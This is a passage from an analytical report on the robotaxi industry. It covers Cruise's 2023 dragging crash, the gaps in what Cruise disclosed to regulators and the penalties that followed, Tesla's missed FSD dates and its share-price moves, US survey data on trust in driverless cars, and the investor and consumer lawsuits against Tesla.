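Cruise's staff had decided to let the video "speak for itself" and then answer questions. Notes from preparing for the NHTSA meeting show that Alicia Fenrick, the deputy general counsel, called the car's second movement the "biggest issue candidly", and Wood had an explanation ready. But Wood, who was playing the video over a poor home internet connection, paused it at the impact to take questions and never restarted it. NHTSA's staff didn't see the second movement, so they didn't ask about it, and Cruise's staff didn't mention it.

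After the DMV meeting, Fenrick wrote to a colleague that her bigger concern was that "no regulator has really clued in that we moved", according to Luu. Another employee reportedly said they were "kind of lucky" that nobody had asked. No one called the DMV back to explain. The DMV received the full video ten days later, after it had heard about the dragging from another government agency.

Cruise also left the dragging out of its first two written reports to NHTSA, which a bad connection can't explain. NHTSA requires companies to describe what happened before, during and after a crash. Cruise gave this job to a paralegal, who said he didn't know about the dragging when he filed the first report. In the second, a week later, Cruise stated that there were no updates, although *Forbes* had by then published a city politician's account of the dragging. Cruise included the dragging in a third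 report in early November, after GM urged the company to be more complete.

### Was it deception?

Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish that Cruise's staff intended to mislead regulators. Its best argument is that hiding the dragging from the DMV alone would have made little sense, because Cruise gave NHTSA the full video within hours and played it repeatedly to city officials.

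The firm blamed poor leadership, a lack of coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to officials. Before the last meeting, for example, David Estrada, who ran government affairs, complained that an SFMTA official was "only capable of looking for fault on us". Cruise's staff considered not showing the SFMTA any video, in case it leaked. They trusted the SFMTA less than any other agency, but it attended the only meeting where officials saw the full video.

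The finding on intent needs some caution because Quinn Emanuel did not interview any regulators and its clients included both Cruise and GM. In *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) wrote that the report gave almost no detail about GM's role. He also argued that, whatever happened with the regulators, Cruise had misled the public, and that at some point this became intentional. The evidence supports him, since staff repeated a statement to reporters after learning that it was untrue.

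In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false written report to influence NHTSA's investigation. The admission doesn't strictly conflict with Quinn Emanuel's finding, which Cruise had summarised as covering the oral briefings on 3 October. But it makes it much harder to treat the finding as clearing the company.

### Penalties, job cuts and closure

| Date | Consequence |
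|---|---|
| 24 October 2023 | The DMV suspends Cruise's driverless permits; within days Cruise stops driverless operations in every city |
| 2 November 2023 | Cruise recalls 950 driving systems to correct the software |
| November 2023 | Vogt resigns |
| 14 December 2023 | Cruise cuts 24% of its staff, a day after nine senior employees leave |
| June 2024 | The CPUC imposes a penalty of $112,500 |
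| September 2024 | Cruise agrees to pay NHTSA $1.5 million for incomplete crash reports |
| November 2024 | Cruise agrees to a $500,000 criminal fine and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement |
| 10 December 2024 | GM stops funding Cruise's robotaxi business |

Cruise had almost 4,000 employees (Fortune, 2024) before it cut more than 900 of them in December 2023. It first offered the CPUC $75,000 to settle a case that could have cost it $1.5 million, according to another Fortune (2024) article. Prosecutors would drop the criminal charge if Cruise complied with the deferred prosecution agreement.

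The three penalties came to about $2.1 million, enough to fund Cruise for about nine hours at the $2 billion a year that GM was investing in 2022. Losing the permits did far more damage. Cruise could still test in California with safety drivers, and it resumed some supervised driving in other states in 2024, but it never reopened its driverless service.

### How much did the growth targets matter?

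The evidence is uneven for each step of a story that is easy to tell in hindsight, in which GM demanded a billion dollars, Cruise expanded too fast, and its staff hid a crash that threatened the plan.

A fleet that drives four times as far each week will, on average, encounter a rare fault in a quarter of the time. Growth therefore probably made the crash happen sooner, but it didn't create the software fault. Quinn Emanuel's report doesn't connect the fault to a deadline, but this is weak evidence that deadlines played no part, because the firm was not asked to examine how Cruise managed safety.

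In November 2023 the New York Times reported that company insiders blamed a culture, led by Vogt, that put speed ahead of safety. This is the most direct testimony about growth and safety, but the insiders spoke after the suspension, when they knew the outcome. Cruise had also been willing in 2019 to let a target date pass when its cars weren't ready.

On the afternoon of 3 October, engineers and safety staff asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. Vogt and Gil West, the chief operating officer, refused. They cited the cars' overall safety record, and Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case". Grounding the cars would have hurt the company's plans, but nobody is on record as citing that as a reason.

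There is better evidence that expansion affected what Cruise disclosed. The DMV's director was at Cruise's offices on 3 October because they had already arranged to discuss a larger San Francisco fleet. Two weeks later, a DMV official hinted to Cruise that the department wanted to resolve the crash before moving on to the company's "ramp up plan". On 23 October Prashanthi Raman, another government affairs executive, asked a political consultant why the DMV had gone quiet about the expansion, and learned that the department was considering revoking the permit.

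These details show that Cruise had a motive to keep quiet, because it wanted something from the DMV and bad news made it harder to get. They don't show that anyone kept quiet for that reason. The messages that Quinn Emanuel quotes from that night are about hostile headlines, with Raman writing that the company was "under siege". The firm noted that this came while Cruise was trying to expand, but the firm drew that connection itself. Even at Uber, the evidence links motive to action more closely, because engineers restricted hard braking before the Tempe crash, two days after a colleague asked for smoother rides.

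Although GM had announced the revenue targets, it pressed Cruise to include the dragging in its third report. It did so only after the suspension, when withholding it had become more damaging than disclosure.

Luu thinks the behaviour Quinn Emanuel condemned is normal at technology companies, and that Cruise was probably more open than most large ones. A software firm that waits for customers to notice a fault may face nothing worse than complaints. Cruise's staff seem to have brought that habit to a business where the regulators questioning them could take its cars off the road.

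### Why candour mattered more than dates

Missing the 2019 launch hurt mainly GM and its fellow investors, who could decide whether to keep funding Cruise. No permit depended on that date. Ammann postponed the launch openly, which may even have reassured regulators that Cruise would wait until its cars were ready.

The DMV had no staff in the cars and relied on Cruise for video, sensor data and an explanation of what the software had done. If Cruise left something out, the DMV might not know to ask for it. The DMV said it suspended the permits because the car's behaviour raised doubts about how Cruise's other cars would respond to an injured pedestrian, and because Cruise's omission made it harder to judge whether the cars were safe.

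The first problem had a technical solution. Within weeks Cruise had an update that it said would have kept the car stationary. But the DMV would have to rely partly on Cruise's word that the update worked, and the company had just damaged its credibility. When Estrada wanted to prove that staff had played the full video, Jeff Bleich, the chief legal officer, warned him that "the word of Cruise employees won't be trusted". Cruise may well have been right about the video, but this hardly helped when a forensic check of Wood's computer could not settle which one he had shown.

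The DMV might have suspended the permits even if Cruise had described the dragging at the first meeting, because the injury was severe and the software had made it worse. But in August, the DMV had responded to the fire engine crash by halving the fleet and letting the service continue. That crash was less serious, but the DMV's response suggests that a restriction short of full suspension was possible.

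The loss of trust explains why the cars stopped in October 2023 better than it explains why GM gave up 14 months later. By then GM had put more than $10 billion into Cruise and expected to save $1 billion a year by leaving the business, according to Fortune (2024). S&P Global reported Jacobson as saying that a robotaxi service would need much more time and money, and that GM had talked to potential investors without finding an acceptable deal. Ford and Volkswagen had closed Argo AI without any comparable scandal, so GM might eventually have left anyway. But the suspension had cut off Cruise's fares in its main market, and by then the $1 billion in revenue Jacobson had promised for 2025 was out of reach.

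## How missed dates affect investors, customers and the public

Cruise suffered little when it missed its 2019 launch, and Tesla's shareholders approved a new pay award for Musk after a decade of missed dates. Either these audiences are too forgiving, or they care about something other than dates.

Simple probability gives a rough idea of how much they should forgive. Suppose an audience thinks a forecaster is 70% likely to be reliable, meaning it meets 80% of its announced dates, and 30% likely to be unreliable, meaning it meets only 10%. Out of 100 such forecasters, 70 would be reliable, and 14 of those would miss their first date. Of the 30 unreliable ones, 27 would miss. After one miss, the chance that the forecaster is reliable is therefore 14 in 41, or 34%. Repeating the calculation gives the rest of the table.

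| Record so far | Belief that the forecaster is reliable | Chance of meeting the next date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 59% |
| One miss | 34% | 34% |
| Two misses | 10% | 17% |
| Three misses | 2.5% | 12% |
| Three misses, then a success | 17% | 22% |
| Three misses, then two successes | 62% | 53% |

A single success doesn't restore the lost credibility, even though a success is stronger evidence than a miss in this example. Each miss multiplies the odds of reliability by two-ninths, and each success multiplies them by eight.

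These percentages are illustrative, and the calculation depends on some strong assumptions: the audience knows both success rates, the forecaster never improves, all dates are equally hard to meet, and each miss is independent of the others. It also treats a launch four months late the same as one that never happens.

The last assumption is the most doubtful, because one unsolved problem can cause several misses. Someone who counts Musk's forecasts for 2020 to 2023 as four separate misses should have only 0.6% belief left, while someone who counts them as one long mistake should still have 34%. Reasonable people can therefore disagree about whether to take the next date seriously, even when they have seen the same record.

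Meeting an easy target also does less to restore credibility. If an unreliable forecaster could meet such a target 60% of the time, meeting it after three misses would raise belief that the forecaster is reliable only from 2.5% to 3.3%. Tesla started Cybercab production on time, but this required only a few cars, so it was closer to this kind of success than to those in the table.

### Why investors may still pay

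A shareholder can doubt every announced date and still want the shares, because a delay removes only part of the value of a future payment. If a business will pay C after t years with probability p, and investors use a discount rate of r, that payment is worth pC/(1 + r)ᵗ today. At a 10% discount rate, a certain $100 in five years is worth $62.09 now. If the payment slips to the sixth year, its value today falls about 9%, to $56.45.

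Doubt about whether the payment will ever arrive reduces its value much more than a delay does. Halving the probability of payment halves its value, while a delay would have to exceed seven years to do the same. An investor who expects the payment to be late but enormous can reasonably ignore a missed deadline that would infuriate a customer.

This reasoning has limits. If the date slips by a year every year, the $100 is always five years away and its value stays at $62.09 instead of growing by 10% a year. The investor loses that return even though no single day brings an alarming fall. A late programme also has to keep paying its engineers, and a rival may take the market in the meantime. Repeated misses are also some evidence that the product won't arrive, or will be smaller than promised, so faith in eventual delivery can't be completely separate from the dates.

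### Tesla's valuation and the fall of July 2026

Tesla fits the "late, but enormous" pattern. Before its second-quarter results in July 2026, it was worth about $1.48 trillion and its shares traded at more than 166 times expected earnings, according to BNN Bloomberg. Those figures imply annual earnings of about $9 billion. At 30 times earnings, a generous multiple for a carmaker, Tesla would have been worth about $270 billion, less than a fifth of its market value. Most of the rest depended on businesses that Tesla had barely started, chiefly robotaxis and humanoid robots. Because the share price combines the two, it doesn't show how much investors were paying for self-driving cars alone.

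Tesla's shares fell 14.5% on 23 July, the day after the results, to close at $319.69, according to The Motley Fool's *Stock Market Today, July 23* (2026). The S&P 500 index lost 1.2% that day. News reports that morning put Tesla's fall at nearly 10%, but it grew during the day. The company lost roughly $215 billion in value.

Musk and his executives were more guarded about robotaxis on the earnings call than they had been a year earlier. Barclays analysts had already written that many investors saw Tesla's expansion as "slow", and The Motley Fool's *Why Tesla Stock Crashed Today* (2026) listed missed development timelines among investors' frustrations.

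But Tesla had also just published poor results. S&P Global's *Tesla shares slide as multibillion-dollar capex surge commences* (2026) reports earnings more than 38% below analysts' expectations, negative cash flow and record capital spending of $5.79 billion, up 142% from a year earlier. *Earnings at Musk's Tesla fall as spending on research cuts into profit* (Veiga, 2026) attributes the lower profit to research spending, which outweighed a sharp rise in car sales. At a 10% discount rate, a delay alone would cause a fall of this size only if it pushed back everything investors expected from Tesla by about 20 months. The earnings are a more obvious explanation for much of the fall, though nobody can say exactly how much.

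Tesla's earlier results offer a slightly cleaner comparison because weak earnings can't explain the fall in its share price. In April 2026 Tesla beat analysts' forecasts for both profit and revenue, yet its shares closed 3.7% lower the next day (Barchart, 2026). On the earnings call, Musk had tempered expectations for robotaxis, but he had also raised planned spending for the year by $5 billion, to $25 billion, which may have contributed to the fall.

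On 11 July 2024 news emerged that Tesla would postpone its robotaxi unveiling by about two months. This is the best test of how investors react to a missed date, because it involved no earnings news. The shares fell by about 8%, the worst performance that day in both the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq-100, according to *Tesla pushes back big robotaxi unveiling*. A two-month delay should reduce the value of a future payoff by only about 1.6%. Investors may have taken the postponement as a sign of deeper trouble. The shares had also risen for 11 trading days in a row, so some investors were probably looking for a reason to sell. One day is too little evidence to tell which explanation is right.

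A bold new date doesn't reliably help the share price. On a call in July 2025, Musk forecast robotaxis for half the US population but also warned of rough quarters ahead. Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla's shares had held steady when the weak results came out, but they opened 9% lower the next morning.

Tesla was still worth more than $1.2 trillion after its share price fell in July 2026. That valuation shows that enough people with enough money still believe in the company, but not that the average person who has followed Musk's forecasts still believes them. People who lose faith in a company sell its shares, often to people who have more faith in it, so the remaining shareholders are more likely to be believers.

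### Customers who paid in advance

An investor who loses faith in Tesla can sell their shares within seconds, but someone who bought the FSD package for an older Tesla can't sell the software separately. They have to wait, trade in the car or try to get their money back.

Owners of cars with Hardware 3 have the clearest grievance, because Tesla told them in 2019 that the computer was enough for full autonomy. 快科技's *马斯克宣布允许特斯拉HW3老车主转移FSD* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, says about four million cars worldwide have this hardware and some owners paid $8,000 to $15,000 for FSD. Not all of these cars have FSD. Owners who bought it were already waiting for a late product when Musk admitted in April 2026 that their cars can't run it without new parts.

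Musk suggested at the time that Tesla could build small factories to replace the computers and cameras. At the annual shareholder meeting on 3 December, an owner asked instead to be allowed to move FSD to a new car with the newer hardware, and to get a discount on that car. Musk agreed to both, but didn't give the size of the discount, a starting date or any conditions. He also gave no clear update on the factories.

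Two days later, Hale (2026) pointed out in *Musk Says Yes to an FSD Transfer for HW3 Owners* that Tesla's website still described the transfer programme as having ended on 31 March. Two days isn't long to update a website, but an owner who wanted to order a car that weekend had to decide whether to rely on Musk's spoken statement or Tesla's written one.

Other owners had already learned that the written terms matter more. Some people ordered the cheapest Cybertruck, Tesla's pickup, intending to transfer FSD from the car they were trading in. Tesla then changed the programme's terms, and they could transfer it only by spending another $20,000, according to InsideEVs' *Tesla Apparently Won't Let Cybertruck Buyers Transfer FSD Without Spending Another $20k*.

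A transfer is also worth little to someone who doesn't want another Tesla. Those who do buy one must still watch the road, even with FSD 15, which Tesla began sending out on 21 November 2026. They are therefore relying on the same kind of promise that Tesla has already broken once, that the hardware they are buying will be good enough for unsupervised driving. Some owners have gone to court instead, as the next section describes.

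FSD subscriptions have grown by two-thirds in a year despite the missed dates. Subscribers pay monthly for what the car does now and can cancel if it disappoints them, whereas buyers in 2019 paid thousands of dollars for what it would do one day. The growth is therefore good evidence that many drivers like the driver assistance, but weak evidence that they believe Tesla's dates. Subscriptions also move the risk of delay from the customer to Tesla, which has to keep the product worth paying for.

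Some of the damage may not show up among subscribers, because it affects people who never buy the car. In August 2025, *As Tesla and Google's Waymo move forward with autonomous driving* (Molla, 2025) reported a survey by the Electric Vehicle Intelligence Report, a polling service. About a third of respondents said that FSD made them less likely to buy a Tesla, and about half thought it should be illegal. Those results are a problem for Tesla in particular, but about 70% also said they wouldn't ride in any robotaxi, which affects the whole industry.

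Neither figure shows what caused the distrust. Annoyance that FSD is late would be little reason to ban it. People who wanted a ban may have been thinking of crashes, of a neighbour's car braking for no apparent reason, or of Musk's politics (he worked for the Trump administration in the first months of 2025).

### What the public thinks

For years, the American Automobile Association (AAA) has asked US drivers whether they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving vehicle. The table shows the results alongside some of the events between surveys.

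| Survey | Afraid to ride | Events since the previous survey listed |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 78% | |
| December 2017 | 63% | Waymo begins tests with nobody at the wheel |
| Spring 2018 | 73% | Uber's fatal crash in Tempe |
| Early 2019 | More than 70% | Waymo launches a paid service with safety drivers |
| 2022 | 55% | Targets for 2020 and 2021 pass; AAA changes its survey method |
| 2023 | 68% | Argo AI closes; Tesla opens the FSD beta to all North American buyers |
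| 2024 | 66% | The Cruise crash and suspension |
| January 2025 | 61% | GM stops funding Cruise's robotaxis; Waymo expands |

*Majority of Americans Fear Riding in Self-Driving Cars, Poll Finds* (Gajanan, 2017) reported the first figure. Fear seemed to be fading by January 2018, when *A Majority of U.S. Drivers Still Don't Trust Self-Driving Cars* (Korosec, 2018) reported that 20 million more drivers would trust a ride in a self-driving car than a year earlier. After the crash in Tempe, *American Drivers Grow More Afraid of Driverless Vehicles* (Insurance Journal, 2018) recorded the ten-point rise, and *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn* (Korosec, 2018) linked the rise to that crash and other recent incidents. Musk's deadline for a coast-to-coast drive had also just passed, but a death that led the national news is a much better explanation for a sudden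 rise in fear than the missed demonstration.

Fear had barely eased a year later, according to Automotive Fleet's *Most Drivers Remain Fearful of Autonomous Vehicles* (2019). AAA's *Consumer Sentiment on Automated Vehicles* (2020), based on 1,301 interviews, warns that the 2020 results aren't directly comparable with earlier ones. In that survey, 12% of drivers said they would trust a ride in a self-driving car and 28% didn't know how they felt, according to METRO Magazine's *Only 12% of drivers would feel safe in driverless car, report says* (2020). With so many people unsure, the share who are afraid can rise or fall a lot without anyone moving between trust and fear.

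CarList's *Self-Driving Technology Concerns On The Rise* reported a 13-point rise between 2022 and 2023, the largest change in the newer series. It is also the change most likely to be due to missed dates, because the industry had missed its targets for 2020 and 2021 and no driverless-car crash had caused an outcry like the one over Tempe. But federal investigators were examining fatal crashes involving driver assistance, and Musk had bought Twitter in October 2022 and become much more divisive. AAA's figures can't show which of these mattered.

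The recent improvement is small. *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (F&I and Showroom, 2025) reports that the share of drivers afraid of self-driving vehicles fell from 66% to 61%. In AAA's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists*, Puma reports that the share who would trust a ride rose from 9% to 13%. Of the 1,095 adults AAA interviewed, 888 qualified for the study. With two samples of about 900, chance alone could produce a difference of four or five points. In October 2026, Broderick also reported, in *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns*, that people might be warming to the technology.

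The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a separate research body, has a more consistent series. Its *Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) draws on surveys of about 2,000 people a year, who watched a video about the levels of automation before answering. Respondents said how far they would trust a car at each level from 2 to 5 to avoid a crash. Trust in Level 2, driver assistance, rose over the six years, while trust in Levels 4 and 5 fell.

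The foundation also surveyed the same 316 drivers at the start and end of the period. The number who preferred a Level 4 or 5 car fell from 107 to 80. Of those who had first preferred Level 5, 57% later chose a lower level, but this figure is less informative than the totals because people at the top of a scale can only move down. Nearly half of those who had first wanted no automation moved up. This group wasn't representative of the country, and the full national samples showed no significant trend in preference for Level 4 or 5.

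Drivers became less comfortable with robotaxis and self-driving private cars but more comfortable with fully automated trains, so they didn't turn against automation in general. The foundation's researchers suggest that coverage of robotaxi crashes and risky driving, such as passing stopped school buses, may explain the difference, but they didn't test the idea.

### Would people ride in a robotaxi?

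Most Americans say they are unlikely or unwilling to use a robotaxi, although the size of the majority depends on the wording of the question. In Marist Poll's *Self-Driving Taxis, October 2025* (2025), 56% of 1,542 adults said they were "not very" or "not at all" likely to try "a self-driving taxi service such as Waymo" if they had access to one. In a March 2026 survey of 2,081 people by the Electric Vehicle Intelligence Report, 53% said they were not willing to use robotaxis, according to hi-tech.ua's *Robotaxis still not mainstream*.

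*5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*, a Pew Research Center report (Bishop, 2026), covers a February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults. In it, 71% said they would be "not too" or "not at all" comfortable in a driverless car, 16% said they would be somewhat comfortable, and only 7% said they would be extremely or very comfortable. The margin of error was 1.6 points (Pew Research Center, 2026).

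Experience seems to make a large difference. Among people who had ridden in a driverless car, 40% would be extremely or very comfortable, compared with 5% of everyone else. Much of that gap could be selection, since nervous people are less likely to book a ride. A 2024 robotaxi study by J.D. Power, a consumer research firm, offers a fairer comparison. Confidence was 20% among the general public without experience of the cars and 34% among people who lived in cities with robotaxis but had never used one. The city residents hadn't chosen to ride, though their cities may differ from the rest of the country in other ways.

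Most of the 1,280 Los Angeles County residents surveyed in spring 2026 remained sceptical of the safety of autonomous ride-hailing, and only 5% had recently used it, even though Waymo is well established there, according to MyNewsLA's *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026).

Many people are also wrong about the safety record. In YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2025), a survey of 1,164 adults, 42% expected widespread use of driverless cars to increase deaths and injuries on the roads. Waymo's results so far suggest fewer injuries. People may hold this belief because they haven't seen those results or because they remember the Tempe crash, even if they have never heard of a missed deadline.

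### Separating missed dates from everything else

More Americans now expect driverless cars to arrive soon, which suggests that broken promises have not ruined the technology's credibility. In *More Americans See Driverless Car Future; Few Show Interest*, James reports Gallup's finding that 31% of Americans in October 2025 expected driverless cars to be in common use within five years, up from 19% in 2018. But belief in their safety declined over the same period, as the share who thought roads would be safest with all or mostly human-driven cars rose from 47% to 58%.

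The 2018 figure also suggests that the missed dates did so little harm partly because most people had never believed them and so weren't very disappointed. When GM was promising robotaxis for 2019 and Ford for 2021, four-fifths of the public did not expect driverless cars to be common even by 2023, and they were right.

In AAA's 2019 survey, 55% of respondents still thought most cars would be able to drive themselves by 2029, according to Insurance Journal. That now looks far too optimistic. More recently, the TBD National Center, a research centre at the University of Texas, surveyed 8,567 adults and found that just over half doubted self-driving cars would be widely available soon.

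None of these surveys isolates the effect of missed dates from the effects of crashes, politics and direct experience. The AAA Foundation asked about malfunctions, hacking, price and privacy, but not about distrust of companies' promises, so it couldn't have detected that distrust. Gallup's respondents had seen seven years of both missed targets and growth at Waymo.

An experiment could better separate the effects of missed dates from those of crashes. Researchers could show one random group a company's missed dates, a second its crashes and a third neither, then ask everyone when they expect the company to deliver, how safe they think its cars are and whether they would ride in one. If the first group doubted only the company's next date, missed dates would mainly be a problem for forecasters. If that group also thought the cars were less safe than the third group did, the industry would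 have more reason to worry.

### Too much trust

Some people make the opposite mistake and trust a car that needs their supervision. In a 2019 survey, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety gave 2,005 drivers the names of five driver-assistance systems without naming the carmakers or describing what the systems did. For "Autopilot", Tesla's name, 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with at most 33% for any of the other names, which included "ProPilot Assist" and "Super Cruise". About 6% thought they could safely nap while using Autopilot, twice the share for the others.

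Many participants had probably heard of Autopilot already, so their answers may have reflected Tesla's reputation as well as the word itself. The AAA Foundation avoided this problem in a 2020 experiment by inventing names. Ninety people learned about the same driver-assistance system. Half knew it as "AutonoDrive" and heard mainly about its abilities, while the other half knew it as "DriveAssist" and heard mainly about its limits. In the first group, 42% said the name had made them think the car was more capable than it was, compared with 11% in the second. Because the names and the briefings changed together, the experiment can't show how much the name alone contributed, though customers usually get a name and marketing claims together too.

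The misunderstanding is common outside experiments. In AAA's 2023 survey, 22% of respondents expected systems with names like Autopilot to drive the car without any supervision, according to Automotive Fleet's *Survey Reveals Increasing Fear of Self-Driving Cars*. Some regulators have objected to such names. Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* that FSD is now called "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe. Tesla has kept the old name in the United States.

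Missed dates can contribute to overtrust. A driver who hears every year that the car will need no supervision by December has some reason to think it already needs very little. Even drivers who have stopped believing the dates may still think the technology is nearly finished. This impression becomes harder to correct as the software improves, because drivers see it confirmed on almost every trip.

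In the same 2023 survey, 68% of drivers were afraid of self-driving cars, so a campaign to increase trust would have been aimed at the majority. It could also have encouraged the 22% who already trusted driver assistance too much. Their mistake is more dangerous, because a driver who naps behind the wheel of a Level 2 car may kill somebody, while a person who refuses a Waymo ride only misses a convenient trip.

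Companies can reduce both mistakes by being exact about what a car does now. *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (Kahl, 2021) summarises psychological research suggesting that people lose faith in a machine faster than in a person after a similar mistake. It recommends that companies prepare the public for some crashes and avoid promising infallibility, while still explaining the safety benefits. The advice is sensible, but the paper is a short review and doesn't test it.

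### Does one company's failure hurt its rivals?

How much one company's missed date hurts the credibility of others should depend on what people think caused the miss. If Ford misses its date because driverless cars are harder to build than anyone thought, people should trust Nissan's date less too. But if Musk misses his because he is unusually optimistic, that is a reason to doubt his predictions and little reason to doubt Waymo's. The cluster of missed dates in 2020 and 2021 was good evidence of a shared difficulty, while Tesla's misses since Waymo began driverless service are more plausibly due to problems specific to Tesla.

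Crashes can affect the whole field. In 2018, AAA asked about self-driving vehicles in general, and fear rose by ten points after a crash involving one company's test car.

The Cruise crash in October 2023 had much less effect on public opinion. AAA's next survey found slightly less fear than the one before. J.D. Power's *Stakes are High and Consumer Confidence is Fragile for Automated Vehicles* (2023) put the company's yearly index of consumers' readiness for self-driving vehicles at 37 out of 100 two days after the crash, too soon for the scandal to have affected it. A year later the index was 39, according to J.D. Power's *Mobility Confidence Index Study* (2024). Auto Dealer Today's *Trust of Autonomous Cars Not Automatic* (2026) reported that it was still 39 in 2026, based on a survey of nearly 3,000 vehicle owners.

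Annual national surveys could easily miss a sharp drop that lasted a few months or was confined to San Francisco. Their averages also include people who have never heard of Cruise. The index fell five points between 2021 and 2023, before the crash, and has since recovered less than half of that. JD Power's *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026) reports that awareness of the technology is growing but confidence is lagging behind.

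Waymo's passenger numbers are a more direct measure, and they rose quickly after Cruise's collapse. Waymo provided more than 14 million paid trips in 2025, out of about 20 million since 2020, according to The Daily Upside. Waymo didn't need most of the public's trust to grow. In Pew's survey, 23% of adults said they would be at least somewhat comfortable in a driverless car. That is about 60 million people, far more than Waymo has cars to carry. Its growth therefore doesn't prove that Cruise did it no harm, because a company with a waiting list can lose many potential customers and still fill every car.

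A company can benefit when a rival fails. Cruise's suspension removed Waymo's main driverless competitor in San Francisco, and each year that Tesla is late gives Waymo another year to start service in new cities without much competition.

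## How regulators and courts respond to missed promises

Missing a launch date is rarely unlawful in itself, and courts usually cannot punish an executive who believed the forecast when making it. Authorities act instead on misleading descriptions, defects, missing data and false statements. Each has its own legal test, and a missed date does little to satisfy most of them.

| Route | What someone has to show | Result so far |
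|---|---|---|
| Fraud suit by investors | A statement that was false or misleading when made, and intent or extreme recklessness | Tesla won in 2024 and again on appeal in 2025 |
| Class action by buyers | A statement likely to mislead a reasonable consumer, which reached the whole class | An appeal court undid the class in October 2026; nobody has ruled on whether the statement was false |
| California licensing case | Advertising that the company knew, or should have known, was misleading | The DMV ruled against Tesla in December 2025 |
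| US safety recall | A defect that creates an unreasonable risk to safety | Tesla recalled every car in the FSD beta in 2023 |
| Crash reporting and permits | Missing or false information, or unsafe cars | Cruise lost its California driverless permits in 2023 |
| European approval | Safety at least equal to what existing rules require | The Netherlands approved FSD (Supervised) in April 2026; an EU vote is pending |

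### Why Tesla's investors lost

In 2023 investors sued Tesla and Musk in federal court in California (*Lamontagne v. Tesla*). They alleged that between 2019 and 2023 the company had misrepresented how safe its self-driving technology was, what it could do and when it would be ready.

Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín dismissed the investors' suit against Tesla and Elon Musk over self-driving technology on 30 September 2024. She found that most of the statements were forecasts that the law protects, were too general to sue over, or were not false when Tesla made them. She also found that the investors had failed to show that Musk had the necessary state of mind (Bloomberg Law, *Tesla, Musk Get Investor Lawsuit Over Self-Driving Tech Tossed*, 2024).

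Congress created a safe harbour for forecasts in 1995 so that companies could discuss their plans without being sued each time one failed. It protects a forward-looking statement if the company identifies it as one and gives meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. It also protects a forecast without such warnings unless investors can show that the speaker actually knew it was false.

Tesla argued that eight of the statements about safety and timing were puffery, meaning they were too general to support a claim. Electrek quotes the passage of the order on them. Courts in that part of the country do not let investors sue over "vague, generalized assertions of corporate optimism", because no reasonable investor would rely on them. Electrek observed that the win had a drawback for Tesla, because a judge had agreed that Musk's statements were "mere puffing".

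Puffery was only one of several grounds, and it is a poor defence for a specific date. "We're very confident in our progress" is vague, but "a million robotaxis next year" is specific enough to check. To defend a specific date, a company usually needs the safe harbour for forward-looking statements or a finding that the speaker believed the date.

The judge allowed the investors to amend their complaint, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Defeats Investor Lawsuit Over Musk's Autopilot Marketing* (2024). They appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for the western states, which upheld the dismissal on 2 December 2025. Its decision, *Oakland County Voluntary Employees' Beneficiary Association v. Tesla Inc* (2025), doesn't mention puffery. The three judges held that the investors had not adequately alleged either a false statement or intent to deceive.

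At this stage of a case, judges assume that the investors' factual allegations are true and ask whether they would be enough to support a claim. Because Tesla told owners to stay fully attentive, the judges read Musk's safety claims as meaning that a driver with the technology was safer than a driver without it. Musk had also called the software "capable of zero intervention drives", but the judges did not take this to mean that it no longer needed a driver, since he had mentioned having to intervene himself.

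Eight of the statements concerned timing, and the judges classed at least four of them as opinions. Under *Omnicare*, a 2015 Supreme Court decision, investors can challenge an opinion if the speaker didn't hold it, if it contained a false statement of fact, or if the speaker left out facts about its basis that a reasonable investor would expect. The investors had not shown that Musk disbelieved his own dates.

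The investors relied partly on Tesla's statements to the California DMV in late 2020 and March 2021, when its staff described City Streets as driver assistance. The judges rejected this argument for three reasons. First, the letters could not show that Musk's earlier statements were false when he made them. Second, Tesla had never told the DMV that his timeline was impossible, only that he was extrapolating. Third, City Streets was only one feature. The third reason is the weakest, since full autonomy depended on that feature, but the investors needed to overcome all three.

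The investors also had to support a "strong inference" that Musk was at least deliberately reckless, and it had to be as convincing as any innocent explanation. Tesla had repeatedly warned investors that development might take longer than planned. Former employees described problems they had seen but could only speculate about what Musk knew. The investors pointed out that he had sold a large part of his shares, but he needed cash to buy Twitter.

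Musk's January 2021 forecast was an overpromise, but the court instead asked whether he honestly believed it. An executive can therefore overpromise for years without breaking securities law, provided he is sincere and the company publishes its warnings.

The test also makes executives harder to sue if they never ask engineers for a written estimate, because an executive who receives one and announces an earlier date has created evidence against himself. Courts can treat wilful ignorance as recklessness, but investors have to prove it before they can see most of the company's internal documents.

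The judges refused to reconsider, as Mealey's *9th Circuit Won't Rehear Case Alleging Tesla Misled About Self-Driving Technology* (2026) reported in January. Their ruling is not a binding precedent. Companies that have recently settled certain fraud-related cases with the government can't use the safe harbour, but the judges didn't decide whether an earlier Tesla settlement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) counted.

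### Why buyers can't yet sue together

Thomas LoSavio bought a Model S in early 2017 and paid $8,000 extra for two software packages, $3,000 of it for FSD. He says he relied on Tesla's claims that the car already had the hardware for full self-driving and that a Tesla would soon drive itself across the country. He says the second claim led him to assume that the software would reach him within a year or two.

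Tesla's hardware claim is legally easier to challenge than Musk's predicted date. It described cars Tesla was then building, so it was either true or false when published, and a court can judge it without asking how confident Musk was about the future.

Consumers also face an easier test than investors. Under California's consumer protection laws, a buyer has to show that a company made a claim that would mislead a reasonable person about something important, but not that the company intended to mislead. LoSavio also alleged fraud and negligence, for which he would have to show that Tesla knew the claim was false or had no reasonable grounds for it.

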